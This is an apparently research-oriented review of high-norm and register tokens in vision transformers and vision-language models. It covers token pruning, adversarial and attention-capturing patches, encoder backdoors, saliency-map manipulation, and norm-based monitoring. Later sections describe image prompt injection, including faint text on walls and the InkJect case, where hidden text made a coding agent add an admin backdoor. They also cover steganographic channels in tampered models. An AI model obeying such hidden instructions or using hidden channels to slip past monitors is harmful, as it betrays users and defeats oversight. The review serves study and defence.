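In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang and colleagues found 100 register neurons in the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B and moved their activity into a test-time register, which they did not pass to the language model. The patches that would have become high-norm tokens stayed in the language model's input as ordinary tokens. The average score over eight benchmarks was 46.2 both before and after, and no single benchmark changed by more than 0.8 points.

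The attention maps did change. Jiang and colleagues averaged the attention from the answer word to the image over all layers and heads. In their example images, the map had bright spots at the encoder's outliers, and the spots disappeared when the outliers moved to the register. This supports Luo and colleagues on the narrow point that the encoder's high-norm tokens can attract attention in the language model, and Fan and colleagues on the more practical point that the model can work without them. One of the cleaner maps also showed that the model had picked out the wrong person when asked about the man closest to the camera.

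Other researchers have compared these tokens with the ones that cover the object in question. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) did this in LLaVA-1.5 and a smaller related model, replacing groups of tokens with an average token and counting how many correct answers became wrong. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used a similar method on three models, treating tokens with norms more than two standard deviations above the mean as register-like. The table gives the percentage of objects that each model still named once they had replaced the tokens.

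| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Tokens covering the object | 19.4 | 31.4 | 33.2 |
| Random 8% of tokens | 56.6 | 63.9 | 83.1 |
| Register-like tokens | 59.5 | 65.0 | 83.4 |

The register-like row shows almost no change, but it covers only about 1% of the tokens in LLaVA, and replacing a random 1% also changed almost nothing. The object row is more informative about the role of the high-norm tokens. These tend to be in the background, so most of them should have survived when the researchers replaced the object's tokens. If they held a usable list of what was in the picture, the model could have used them to name the object, but it usually failed to do so. However, Schaumlöffel and colleagues had excluded images dominated by one object, and a short summary is most likely to leave out the smaller objects that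 remained.

Video models depend on object tokens in a similar way. *CircuitProbe* (2025) reports that replacing 573 object tokens in the video version of LLaVA-NeXT lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by 92.6%, while replacing 900 random tokens lowered it by 10.7%.

### Newer models

Results from LLaVA-1.5 do not hold for every later model. Fan and colleagues found no clusters of nearly identical image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* covers ten recent models and finds that whether visual sinks appear depends largely on the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models. Visual sinks receive 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. The two models were also trained differently, so the language model may not explain the whole gap.

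This study counts an image token as a sink if it does not cover the object in question and, in the layer where sinks are strongest, receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if the image attention were split equally among all image tokens. The encoder's high-norm tokens in LLaVA-1.5 receive about seven times as much attention as an ordinary token on average, so they would be weak sinks at most by this standard.

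The sinks' keys point in a similar direction. Let kⱼ be the key of image token j, k̄ the average image key and k_t the key of the strongest text sink. The cosine similarity between kⱼ − k̄ and k_t − k̄ separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models that had strong sinks. The length of a token's vector in the language model did not reliably identify sinks. Experiments on four models showed that the key's direction causes the attention. When the researchers gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received more than 90% of the image attention.

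They removed a sink by changing its key so that it was no more aligned with the text sink's key than a typical image key is. In the same four models, the freed attention went back to the text sink, not to the rest of the image, and accuracy changed by at most three points. Fan and colleagues had seen the same shift in LLaVA after deleting the language model's visual sinks. In the newer models, forcing the freed attention onto the image did not raise accuracy, which is another reason to doubt that the gains Kang and colleagues reported came from the visual sinks themselves.

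Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, and for the test images, the text sink was too far back for the question tokens to attend to. Image tokens acted as sinks instead, and their values were of ordinary size. Editing their keys noticeably changed the model's output.

### Discarding tokens by attention score

LLaVA-NeXT, a high-resolution successor to LLaVA-1.5, uses up to 2,880 image tokens per image, and their keys and values take up about a gigabyte of memory. Pruning methods save time and memory by discarding most of the tokens. A common approach ranks tokens by the attention they receive and keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones.

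Ranking image tokens by attention score does provide useful information. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) describes a test on LLaVA-1.5-7B that blocked information flow between image tokens and text. Blocking the high-scoring tokens hurt performance considerably, while blocking the low-scoring ones had little effect. But sinks also rank near the top, even though they aren't relevant to the question.

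Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OccamToken*, measured how much sinks distort the scores using the effective number of attended tokens, which is e raised to the entropy of the attention weights. This number would be 576 if 576 tokens shared the attention equally, but about 25 if one token took 60% and the others shared the rest equally. In their example it was 42, and it rose to 281 when they moved the high-norm activity into a test-time register.

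When a method keeps a fixed number of tokens, sinks probably do harm mainly by taking places that more useful tokens could fill. Four sinks would take only 3% of the places if the method keeps 128 tokens, but 12.5% if it keeps 32. Within one head, a sink lowers all the other weights by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Averaging over heads can change that order, because heads differ in how much attention they give to sinks.

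OccamToken uses the register as a cutoff instead of keeping a fixed number of tokens. It prunes in two stages:

1. At the encoder's output, it keeps a patch token v if the attention from [CLS] to v is at least λ₁ times the attention from [CLS] to the register.
2. At a chosen layer of the language model, it keeps v if the most attention that any word gives it is at least λ₂ times the average attention that the words give the register.

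The constants λ₁ and λ₂ control how aggressive the pruning is. For one kitchen photograph, the first stage cut 576 tokens to 256. The second stage kept 9 of them for a question about the colour of a knife and 17 for a question about whether there were refrigerators to the left of the stove.

The table shows how much of the full model's accuracy each method preserved in LLaVA-1.5-7B. FastV and VisionZip rank tokens by attention, while DivPrune selects tokens that differ from each other.

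| Average tokens kept | FastV (%) | VisionZip (%) | DivPrune (%) | OccamToken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 82.1 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 99.1 |
| 64 | 71.4 | 93.0 | 93.9 | 98.1 |
| 32 | 58.5 | 87.2 | 90.5 | 97.2 |

In LLaVA-NeXT, OccamToken cut 2,880 tokens to about 40 and kept 93.8% of the accuracy on average, but the loss on fine detail was large. The score on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, fell from 61.3 to 51.8, while the score on a test of whether named objects are present barely changed.

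It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing sinks, because OccamToken also adapts the number of tokens to each image and question. The main ablation removes the whole first stage instead of testing these changes separately. DivPrune also beats both attention-based methods without using a register.

The argument for using the register as a cutoff is weaker than the benchmark results. Li and colleagues masked half of the patches and found that the register's vector still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.967 with the original. They conclude that the register contains little local detail, but this is weak evidence because the vector has a few huge coordinates, which can dominate cosine similarity. OccamToken also keeps the register as an input to the language model, whereas Jiang and colleagues left it out. Dropping the register after the second stage would show whether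 its summary of the image helps when only 40 other tokens remain.

Another way to prune is to remove tokens that barely change from one image to the next. Fan and colleagues found that about 30% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens were nearly identical across images and received little attention, and called these dead tokens. Removing them raised the average score from 52.7 to 53.7, with most of the gain on tasks in which the model has to locate an object. Removing the same number of other tokens lowered the average to 50.1. Dead tokens far outnumber high-norm tokens, so removing them saves much more computation.

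## Can an attacker exploit these tokens?

No published attack seems to target high-norm background tokens specifically. Some related attacks disturb the tokens that an image encoder produces or draw attention to one part of a picture. Many of these attacks already succeed most of the time, so the useful question is what high-norm tokens could add to them.

The answer depends on what the attacker can access. Some attackers can only alter the image, for example by holding a printed sign in front of a camera. Others also know the model's weights, which anyone can download for CLIP and DINOv2. A few can change the weights or the code that runs them, for example by publishing a tampered copy of a popular encoder.

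### Altering only the image

In the simplest attack on CLIP, called a typographic attack, someone writes a misleading word on an object with a pen, and the model answers with that word instead of naming the object. Jiang and colleagues tested this on RTA-100, a set of about 1,000 photographs of objects with text written over them. The attack succeeded on OpenAI's CLIP 50.5% of the time.

Attackers who can see only a model's answers can also find weak spots by trial and error. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) describes an attack that alters only the regions the model is most sensitive to. Noise spread over the whole image, with the same limit on how much each pixel could change, needed about twice as many queries and still worked less well. An easy first check on whether high-norm tokens matter would be to compare their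 positions with the sensitive regions.

The overlap is probably small, because high-norm tokens fall on different patches in different images, and an attacker without the weights would have to guess where they are. Drawing on a blank patch may also stop it from becoming a high-norm token, because it would no longer resemble its neighbours. Another blank patch could then become one instead, as Lu and colleagues saw when they blocked attention sinks in CLIP.

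The content of the tokens also seems to matter little to vision-language models, since LLaVA's answers stay about the same without them. False information in the tokens could do more harm than missing tokens, but it would probably have to be unusual, since swapping sink values between images had relatively little effect in experiments by Fesser and colleagues.

### Knowing the weights

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the output, which is enough to defeat most undefended encoders. In *Robustness Tokens* (2025), Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy tested four sizes of DINOv2, each with and without registers. The eight models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 79.8% to 86.3%, and changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels reduced it to less than 1% in all of them.

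The Small and Base models have no high-norm patch tokens, yet they were at least as vulnerable as the larger ones. Registers hardly helped, raising the giant model's accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 0.9%. These attacks can therefore succeed without high-norm patch tokens. The tokens could still make an attack somewhat easier, but all eight scores are close to zero, so showing this would require a weaker attack.

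Pulfer and colleagues suspected that attacks exploit massive activations. Using one image for each of three Large models, they compared the largest activation in every layer before and after an attack. The attack made it much smaller in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP but slightly larger in DeiT-III. One image per model is weak evidence, and an attack that disrupts the whole network would probably change these values as a side effect.

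Their defence gives further reason for doubt. It adds ten learned tokens that the defender keeps secret, and it raised DINOv2-L's accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 62.9%. With the defence, DINOv2-L's largest activations returned to normal, but OpenCLIP's rose above normal. The defence still worked in OpenCLIP, and it also worked in small models that have no massive activations, so restoring normal activations can't be the whole explanation.

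Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that massive activations protect a network. A simple neuron with weights w and bias b switches on or off where wᵀx + b = 0, and the distance of an input x from that boundary is

|wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖

If w = (1, 1) and b = 0, the input (1, −2) is 0.7 from the boundary, while (100, −2) is 69 away. A small change to the image is much less likely to switch the neuron for the second input.

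Setting the four largest activations of a very small vision transformer to zero lowered the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random activations lowered it only to 38.8%. However, zeroing the largest activations also cut ordinary accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so some of the instability may come from general damage to the model. The proof also leaves out layer normalisation, which scales down huge coordinates before they reach the neurons. In the vision transformer whose tokens were examined, the massive activations were in the [CLS] token instead of the background.

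### Patches that capture attention

An attacker who knows the weights can also create an attention sink. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, placed a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The patch covered 0.5% of a standard image and 0.17% of a larger one. They compared an ordinary patch attack with one that also drew the [CLS] token's attention to the patch. The table gives the percentage of images each model still classified correctly.

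| Model | No attack | Ordinary patch | Attention-capturing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, larger images | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.6 | 49.0 | – |

Capturing attention made patch attacks much more effective against ViT-B with larger images, but only slightly more effective against DeiT-B. The effect was largest on DETR, an object detection model. In one version of DETR, average precision fell from 54.4 to 31.8 with an ordinary patch and to 2.1 with an attention-capturing one, although the patch covered less than 0.64% of the image.

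The attacker's patch works like the high-scoring sky patch in the earlier example, but it creates its own sink. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports that naturally damaged patches receive little attention but adversarial ones easily attract it.

*Patch-Fool* (2022) may have come closest to attacking high-norm tokens. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, it targets the patch that receives the most attention in the unaltered image. In a model with high-norm tokens, that patch's token would often be one of them, but the attack appeared before anyone had described these tokens.

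An attack through the background doesn't need these tokens. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) describes an attack from 2018, before vision transformers existed, in which patches covering as little as 2% of the image made a network give a wrong label that the attacker had chosen. The patches did not have to overlap the main object.

### Attacks on vision-language models

Many vision-language models share an encoder, so an attacker who knows the encoder's weights can attack all of them without knowing the language models. In *Break the Visual Perception*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight vision-language models with VT-Attack, which makes small changes to an image so that its tokens no longer match the originals.

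The model Otter described 91.4% of images incorrectly after the attack, compared with 8.9% after slight random noise. It also gave wrong answers to 71.5% of general questions and 82.8% of requests for detail. After the attack, LLaVA described a dog lying on the ground as a person holding a phone.

VT-Attack disturbs all the patch tokens together and also changes the [CLS] token. High-norm tokens could still contribute disproportionately, because one version of the attack measures the change in each token by squared differences, which can be much larger for a long vector than for a short one. The published results don't separate the contribution of high-norm tokens from that of the others.

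The attention-sink attack in *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is less relevant here because its sinks are tokens in the model's generated text, often punctuation marks or articles, rather than image patches. The researchers noticed that descriptions become less accurate after such a token, so they altered images to make more of these sinks form. They made these images using open models, but the images also worked on commercial models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Hallucinated sentences increased by up to 10.90% and hallucinated words by up to 12.74%.

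This increase is modest compared with the effect of VT-Attack, but the answers remain fluent, so a user may not notice. The attack changes the model's internal vectors as well as its attention, so the sinks may not account for the whole effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mention the storage of global information in background patches only as a parallel.

An attacker can also use images to bypass a vision-language model's safety training, but none of the attacks that *VLMSHIELD* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes specifically targets high-norm tokens.

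### What would show that the tokens matter

To show that an attack depends on high-norm tokens, researchers would need at least three comparisons:

1. **Location.** Allow the attack to alter only patches that become high-norm tokens, then only equally plain patches that do not. Both groups should be equally large and equally far from the edge.
2. **The same model with a test-time register.** Move the high-norm activity out of the image and repeat the attack, adapting it to the edited model. Otherwise the attack might fail only because the model has changed.
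3. **Restoring tokens.** After a successful attack, replace the high-norm tokens in a middle layer with their values from the unaltered image. Then do the same with an equal number of ordinary tokens and compare how often the correct answer returns.

The third test is the most informative because it works for any existing attack. If restoring a few high-norm tokens corrected many more predictions than restoring ordinary ones, the attack would be working largely through the high-norm tokens. A weakness of the first test is that altering a patch may change which patches become high-norm.

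### Changing the model

The best direct evidence about what someone could do with these tokens comes from a defence against typographic attacks. Jiang and colleagues used text-recognition software to find the largest block of writing in each RTA-100 image, then used CLIP's register neurons to move the high-norm activity onto the patches containing it. This reduced the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%.

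Painting over the writing with its average colour gave almost the same result, 7.6%, but changed about 10% of the image. The edit changed about 0.02% of the model's neurons and no pixels. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the information from the affected patches is lost from the computation rather than moved elsewhere. Moving the activity onto an equally large area without writing would help confirm this, because the success rate should then stay close to 50%.

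Someone who controls the register neurons could use the same edit to hide a road sign or a warning label from the model, while the photograph would still look normal to a person. But anyone with that much control could blank out the patches directly or replace the whole model. The edit also requires the region's location, which separate software supplied in this experiment. Nobody seems to have shown that altered weights alone can use high-norm tokens to hide a chosen kind of object.

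Attackers who can change a model's weights can already install a backdoor, a well-studied attack that makes the model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in the image. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and similar systems, warns that a single tampered encoder can pass its backdoor on to every system that uses it. One attack in the survey makes vision-language models describe things not in the image.

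Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, built a backdoor for vision transformers whose trigger works in any patch, with an average success rate of 99.13% over four datasets. During training, they also kept the attention maps of images with the trigger close to those of clean images, so that a bright spot would not reveal the trigger. High-norm tokens might also help hide a trigger, since an inspector who is used to seeing bright spots in the sky could dismiss one that a trigger caused. No one has tested this, and PASTA's results suggest that attackers don't need high-norm tokens to hide a trigger.

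High-norm tokens could also interfere with defences. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) found that the model's saliency map clearly highlighted the trigger, and proposed covering the part of the image where the map is brightest before classifying it. In a model with high-norm tokens, this defence could cover a patch of sky instead and leave the trigger visible. Adding a test-time register before drawing the map might prevent this.

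*DetectViT* (2026) looks for triggers by comparing attention heads. It assumes that attention is about equally concentrated in every head for a clean image, and that a trigger concentrates it more in some heads than in others. Attention sinks could make the first assumption false, since heads may rely on them to different degrees even on clean images. The method's false-alarm rate on CLIP and the larger DINOv2 models would show whether this is a problem.

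Backdoored text encoders show a related signal. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) compared 375 clean prompts with 375 that contained a trigger. A clean encoder attended mainly to the start token, but in a backdoored encoder, attention shifted to the trigger. Researchers could check whether a trigger in an image encoder also draws attention away from the high-norm patches.

### Making a saliency map mislead

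An attacker may want to change the explanation of a model's answer without changing the answer, for example to convince an auditor that the model ignores something it uses. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) showed that altering an image can make its saliency map match a chosen target map. The attack worked on gradient-based methods and on methods that carry relevance back through the network.

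Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the weights instead, fine-tuning three convolutional networks so that Grad-CAM and other methods gave misleading maps for the whole validation set, with little loss of accuracy. The effect carried over to explanation methods not used in the fine-tuning. These networks have no patch tokens, so a misleading map does not require high-norm tokens.

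*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) steered CLIP's explanation maps to chosen targets without changing its predictions. CLIP has high-norm tokens, and repeating the attack with a test-time register would show whether those tokens help it succeed.

Anyone who can edit register neurons can change a [CLS] attention map more directly, by moving its bright spots. But this would not reliably make the map point to false evidence. As the typographic experiment shows, moving high-norm activity onto an object also hides that object from the model, which could change the model's answer.

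A test-time register can make a map look more trustworthy than it is, because it removes the stray spots without necessarily making the map faithful. An auditor should therefore run the model independently and test the pixels instead of relying on attention maps from the developer.

### Can token norms reveal an attack?

High-norm tokens are easy to measure, so a monitor could record the norms for every image and raise an alarm when they look unusual. Deciding what counts as unusual is difficult because clean images have high-norm tokens too. Their presence alone therefore doesn't indicate an attack, and the top-2% rule that Baxevanakis and colleagues used cannot serve as an alarm.

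A monitor would need a normal range for each model and layer, calculated from clean images. It would also have to detect changes in both directions, because in the examples from Pulfer and colleagues, attacks lowered the largest activations in two models and raised them in a third. Even then, most alarms could be false. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, and the monitor catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of clean images, only about one alarm in 112 is real.

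A token's norm also reveals very little about its contents. The vectors (500, 3, 1) and (500, −2, 4) from the earlier example have almost the same length, 500.01 and 500.02. An attacker who changed only the small coordinates could easily pass a norm check. Norms are even less useful inside a vision-language model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* compared six ways to detect visual sinks, and only the direction of a token's key worked.

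The position of a high-norm token may be a better sign of tampering than its norm. These tokens normally form on plain patches, so one on a road sign or a line of text would be suspicious. Checking for this would probably catch the edit that hid the writing from CLIP. The check should be easier in models trained with registers. In DINOv2-g with registers, Sun and colleagues found the massive activations in the same register for all four of their example images, so a patch token with a very high norm would stand out.

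An attacker who knows that defenders check norms could try to train a backdoor that keeps them looking normal, as Liu and colleagues did with attention maps. A simpler way to detect a tampered copy of a public encoder is to compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the original developer published. This reveals any change to the weights, even one that doesn't affect the norms, but it doesn't help if the original model already had a backdoor.

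## Is this steganography, and could a message be hidden this way?

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that observers do not suspect there is a message. Encryption makes a message unreadable but does not hide its existence.

Storing a summary of the whole picture in a background token isn't steganography in an ordinary trained model, because nobody is trying to send or hide a message. It looks a little like steganography because the token's position suggests that it describes only sky or wall. Someone who tampered with a model could probably use these tokens to carry a message, but no published scheme seems to do so.

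### A sender, a receiver and a warden

The usual illustration of steganography is Simmons' prisoners' problem, as told in *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024). Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, can exchange messages, but the warden, Eve, monitors them all. Alice takes an ordinary text or picture, called the cover, and uses a key she shares with Bob to hide a secret message in it. Eve defeats them if she can tell that the cover contains a secret message, even if she can't read it.

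In 1998, Cachin turned this into a measure of security. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) gives the definition. If C is the distribution of covers and S the distribution of objects with a secret inside, the system is ε-secure when KL(C, S) < ε, where

KL(C, S) = Σ C(x) log₂(C(x) / S(x))

This is the average evidence, in bits, that Eve gets from a clean object that it is clean. If the last binary digit is 0 in 50% of clean pixels but 60% of Alice's, the sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4), or about 0.029 bits. Eve learns almost nothing from one pixel, but 1,000 independent pixels give her about 29 bits, which is enough to be nearly certain.

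The table shows who plays each part in an ordinary vision transformer and in three ways of hiding a message.

| Case | Sender | Carrier | Receiver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage in an ordinary model | None | Background patch token | Later layers, if they use it | Anyone who assumes that tokens stay local |
| Secret bits in a photograph | A person with a key | Pixels | A person with the same key | Software that looks for statistical traces |
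| Near-invisible text | An attacker | Pixels of a plain area | A vision-language model | The user and text-scanning software |
| A tampered network | Whoever changed it | High-norm or register token | Anyone who can read the token | Anyone who ignores or discards the token |

### Storage without a sender

In an ordinary DINOv2 or CLIP model, the picture determines what a high-norm token holds, so nobody can choose a message. There is no key, and the training objective does not reward concealment. Later layers might count as a receiver, though researchers still dispute how much those layers use the token's content.

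High-norm tokens would also be a poor place to hide a message, because anyone who measures the vectors can immediately pick them out by their length. They misled only people who assumed that each token holds information about just its own patch.

### Why secret bits go into texture

Nobody can write down the distribution of natural photographs, so practical methods for hiding bits in pixels do not calculate Cachin's measure. Holub, Fridrich and Denemark (2014), in *Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain*, explain that the most successful methods minimise a distortion score instead. Their own score, UNIWARD, uses three filters that respond to changes in brightness in the horizontal, vertical and diagonal directions. If W(X) is a filter's response at one place in the cover and W(Y) its response after the change, the score is

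D(X, Y) = Σ |W(X) − W(Y)| / (σ + |W(X)|)

The sum runs over all places and all three filters, and σ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

For example, suppose σ is 1 and a change shifts all three responses by 2. In a dog's fur, where each response might be 19, the distortion is 3 × 2/20 = 0.3. In a perfectly smooth sky, where the responses are 0, it is 3 × 2/1 = 6, or twenty times as much. On the clean vertical edge of a building, where the horizontal response might be 19 and the other two 0, it is 0.1 + 2 + 2 = 4.1.

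Data hidden in a smooth area is easier to detect because software can predict the area from its surroundings and notice any departure from the prediction. Couchot, Couturier and colleagues (2016), in *A Second Order Derivatives based Approach for Steganography*, prefer textured and noisy regions because they are difficult to model. *Adaptive Fuzzy Logic-Based Steganographic Encryption Framework* (2026) still follows this principle, varying the number of bits it hides in each pixel according to the disorder and edges nearby.

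By this standard, the blank patches where high-norm tokens tend to form are among the worst places in a photograph to hide bits.

### Why faint text goes on blank walls

Hidden text for a vision-language model works best in smooth areas of an image, whereas conventional steganography favours textured ones. The model has no key and has to recognise the shapes of letters, which texture would break up. The observer is usually a person glancing at the picture, who is much easier to fool than statistical software.

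The aim is usually prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material a model processes so that it follows them instead of the user's. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues automated this for photographs in *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026). Their program divides a picture into regions and ranks them, preferring large, even areas such as sky, walls or floors. It then writes an instruction there in a colour close to the background. They tested several ways of choosing the colour on GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and the table gives the best success rate for each.

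| Colour of the text | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Each pixel slightly brighter than the one beneath it | 10 |
| Each letter matched to its own background | 25 |
| One colour for the whole text, based on the region's average | 41 |
| The same, with an added instruction to ignore the objects in the picture | 64 |

In the last two rows, the text was 20 brightness levels (out of 255) above the average of its region. Without that difference, the success rate fell from 64% to 18%. Some attempts still worked, probably because real surfaces are never perfectly even. Bright purple text with the same basic instruction worked every time, so attackers have to give up some reliability to stay inconspicuous.

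Nagaraja and colleagues reported no test with human viewers, so these results do not show how inconspicuous the text was. They also did not directly compare success rates on plain and textured regions. The method is bad steganography by Cachin's measure. Software can easily find a difference of 20 levels on an even wall by stretching the contrast, so the attack works only if nobody checks the image this way.

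### InkJect

*Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) describes an image by Riley Goodside that looked like a blank white square. It contained off-white text instructing the model to say it did not know what the image said and to mention a sale at Sephora, a cosmetics shop, and GPT-4V did both.

In July 2026, several news sites reported a similar attack called InkJect. The reports came from DeepKeep, an AI security company that announced the attack in a press release, which ThreatCluster recorded on 1 July in *DeepKeep Reveals InkJect* (2026). DeepKeep also described its tests in a blog post, which Antipov (2026) cites as the source in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*.

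The attacker puts an image in a public code repository and waits for someone's AI agent to process it. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a test in which a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website. Text hidden in the image made the model also add a login system, with administrator credentials that gave the attacker full access.

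DeepKeep disguised text by making it white or nearly white on a white background, or by skewing or distorting it. The skewed or distorted text defeated optical character recognition (OCR), the software that security tools use to extract writing from images. According to Antipov, both methods worked on all four models tested (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5). Davison adds that success rates varied between models, but neither article gives the rates.

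These reports do not link InkJect to high-norm tokens. The hidden words are in the pixels, and the model reads them as it would read a sign. Distorted text does not need a blank background.

High-norm tokens may well hinder such attacks, if they have any effect on them. A letter on a patch whose token becomes high-norm should be harder for the model to read, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* relies on this effect in its defence against typographic attacks. Anyone could test this on an open vision-language model by writing faint instructions across a blank wall in an image and comparing how often the model follows them with and without a test-time register. If it followed them more often with the register, the high-norm tokens had been obscuring some of the letters.

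### A network that learned to hide information

The best precedent for a hidden channel inside a neural network is an accident. CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched pairs to learn from. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Training minimises the loss

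‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

so a photograph has to survive the trip to a map and back. Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated images from real ones, which forces F to produce convincing maps.

These demands conflict because a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so many photographs with different trees and roof colours can fit the same map. Yet the reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the intermediate map showed the roof as plain grey.

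The missing details were in the map after all, as a faint pattern of rapid variation from pixel to pixel. Chu and colleagues made it visible by increasing the local contrast, and it was present even in areas that looked empty. They tested it in several ways:

- Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 was enough to ruin the reconstruction, and so was saving the map as a JPEG. Smoother noise, which varied slowly across the image, did little damage.
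- They drew a tree in two different places on a photograph of a field and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees.
- By optimising a faint pattern directly, they could make G turn almost any map into a chosen photograph.

CycleGAN is much closer to steganography than DINOv2 is. In this comparison, F is the sender, G is the receiver, and the discriminator is the warden, since training penalises any map that looks unusual. Nobody intended to hide anything, but the loss rewarded carrying information inconspicuously. DINOv2's training does not penalise conspicuous tokens, which is consistent with its high-norm tokens being so easy to spot.

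Chu and colleagues also proposed adding a fourth channel to the map's red, green and blue, so that the network could store the extra information there without altering the visible image. This remedy resembles a register token. Other researchers have used the effect deliberately. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes a steganography scheme built on CycleGAN's ability to reverse its own translations.

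### Could a tampered network use these tokens?

The closest published work hides messages in the words that a language model produces. In *TrojanStego* (2025), an attacker tampers with a model so that it leaks secrets this way. The method divides the model's vocabulary into buckets. With two buckets, a word from one stands for 0 and a word from the other stands for 1, so eight words can carry eight bits while the text still reads normally. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) assigns words to buckets by the geometry of their vectors and uses 32 bits to send a four-letter secret. Neither scheme uses high-norm tokens or registers.

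Unlike a language model, a vision encoder takes only an image as input, so tampered weights can pass on only a fixed message or facts about the picture. If an app is supposed to send a server only general features of a photograph, with nothing that identifies the people in it, a tampered encoder could still write a person's identity into a token from the background. Someone who controls the code as well as the weights could put any data there.

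The message also has to leave the encoder. Most systems discard registers at the output, so a message stored in them would reach neither the receiver nor an observer. A few systems pass them on, such as the robot policy RetoVLA and the pruning method OccamToken. High-norm patch tokens are more practical carriers because LLaVA and similar models receive them along with the other patches.

High-norm tokens can hide small changes from any comparison by angle, because a few huge coordinates almost entirely determine the token's direction. If a sender changes (500, 3, 1) to (500, 3, 3), the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.99999. But an observer who knows the normal range of each coordinate could still notice the change. High-norm tokens are so alike from image to image that small departures from the expected values may stand out, as they do in a smooth sky.

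A defender could destroy the message without detecting it. Theorists call a defender who alters what passes through an active warden, and one who only watches a passive warden. An active warden could replace every register with its average over many images, which erases anything specific to one picture, or delete high-norm patch tokens before they reach a language model. The experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues suggest that neither step would reduce accuracy much, and either would destroy a message in the affected tokens about as reliably as JPEG compression destroyed CycleGAN's. A careful sender would therefore do better to spread the message over ordinary patch tokens, which a defender cannot erase without damaging the model's representation of the image.

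### How much information is in one token?

Probe results give a minimum for how much a token reveals about an image's class. Let X be the class, Y the token, K the number of equally likely classes and e the probe's error rate. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

I(X; Y) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The left side is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the token reduces uncertainty about the class. On the right, log₂ K is the number of bits it takes to name a class. The formula subtracts the uncertainty about whether the probe is right, h(e), and the uncertainty about which other class is correct when it is wrong.

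A probe on a high-norm token of DINOv2-L is right 84.5% of the time on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so e = 0.155 and the bound is 9.966 − 0.622 − 1.544, or about 7.8 bits. For a patch from the centre of the image, where the probe is right 73.3% of the time, the bound is about 6.5 bits. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* also gives probe accuracies for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have fewer classes and lead to quite different bounds.

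| Dataset | Classes | Bits needed to name a class | High-norm token: accuracy and minimum bits | Central patch: accuracy and minimum bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.3 | 99.2%, 3.2 | 98.0%, 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 6.6 | 92.8%, 5.8 | 88.1%, 5.3 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 10.0 | 84.5%, 7.8 | 73.3%, 6.5 |

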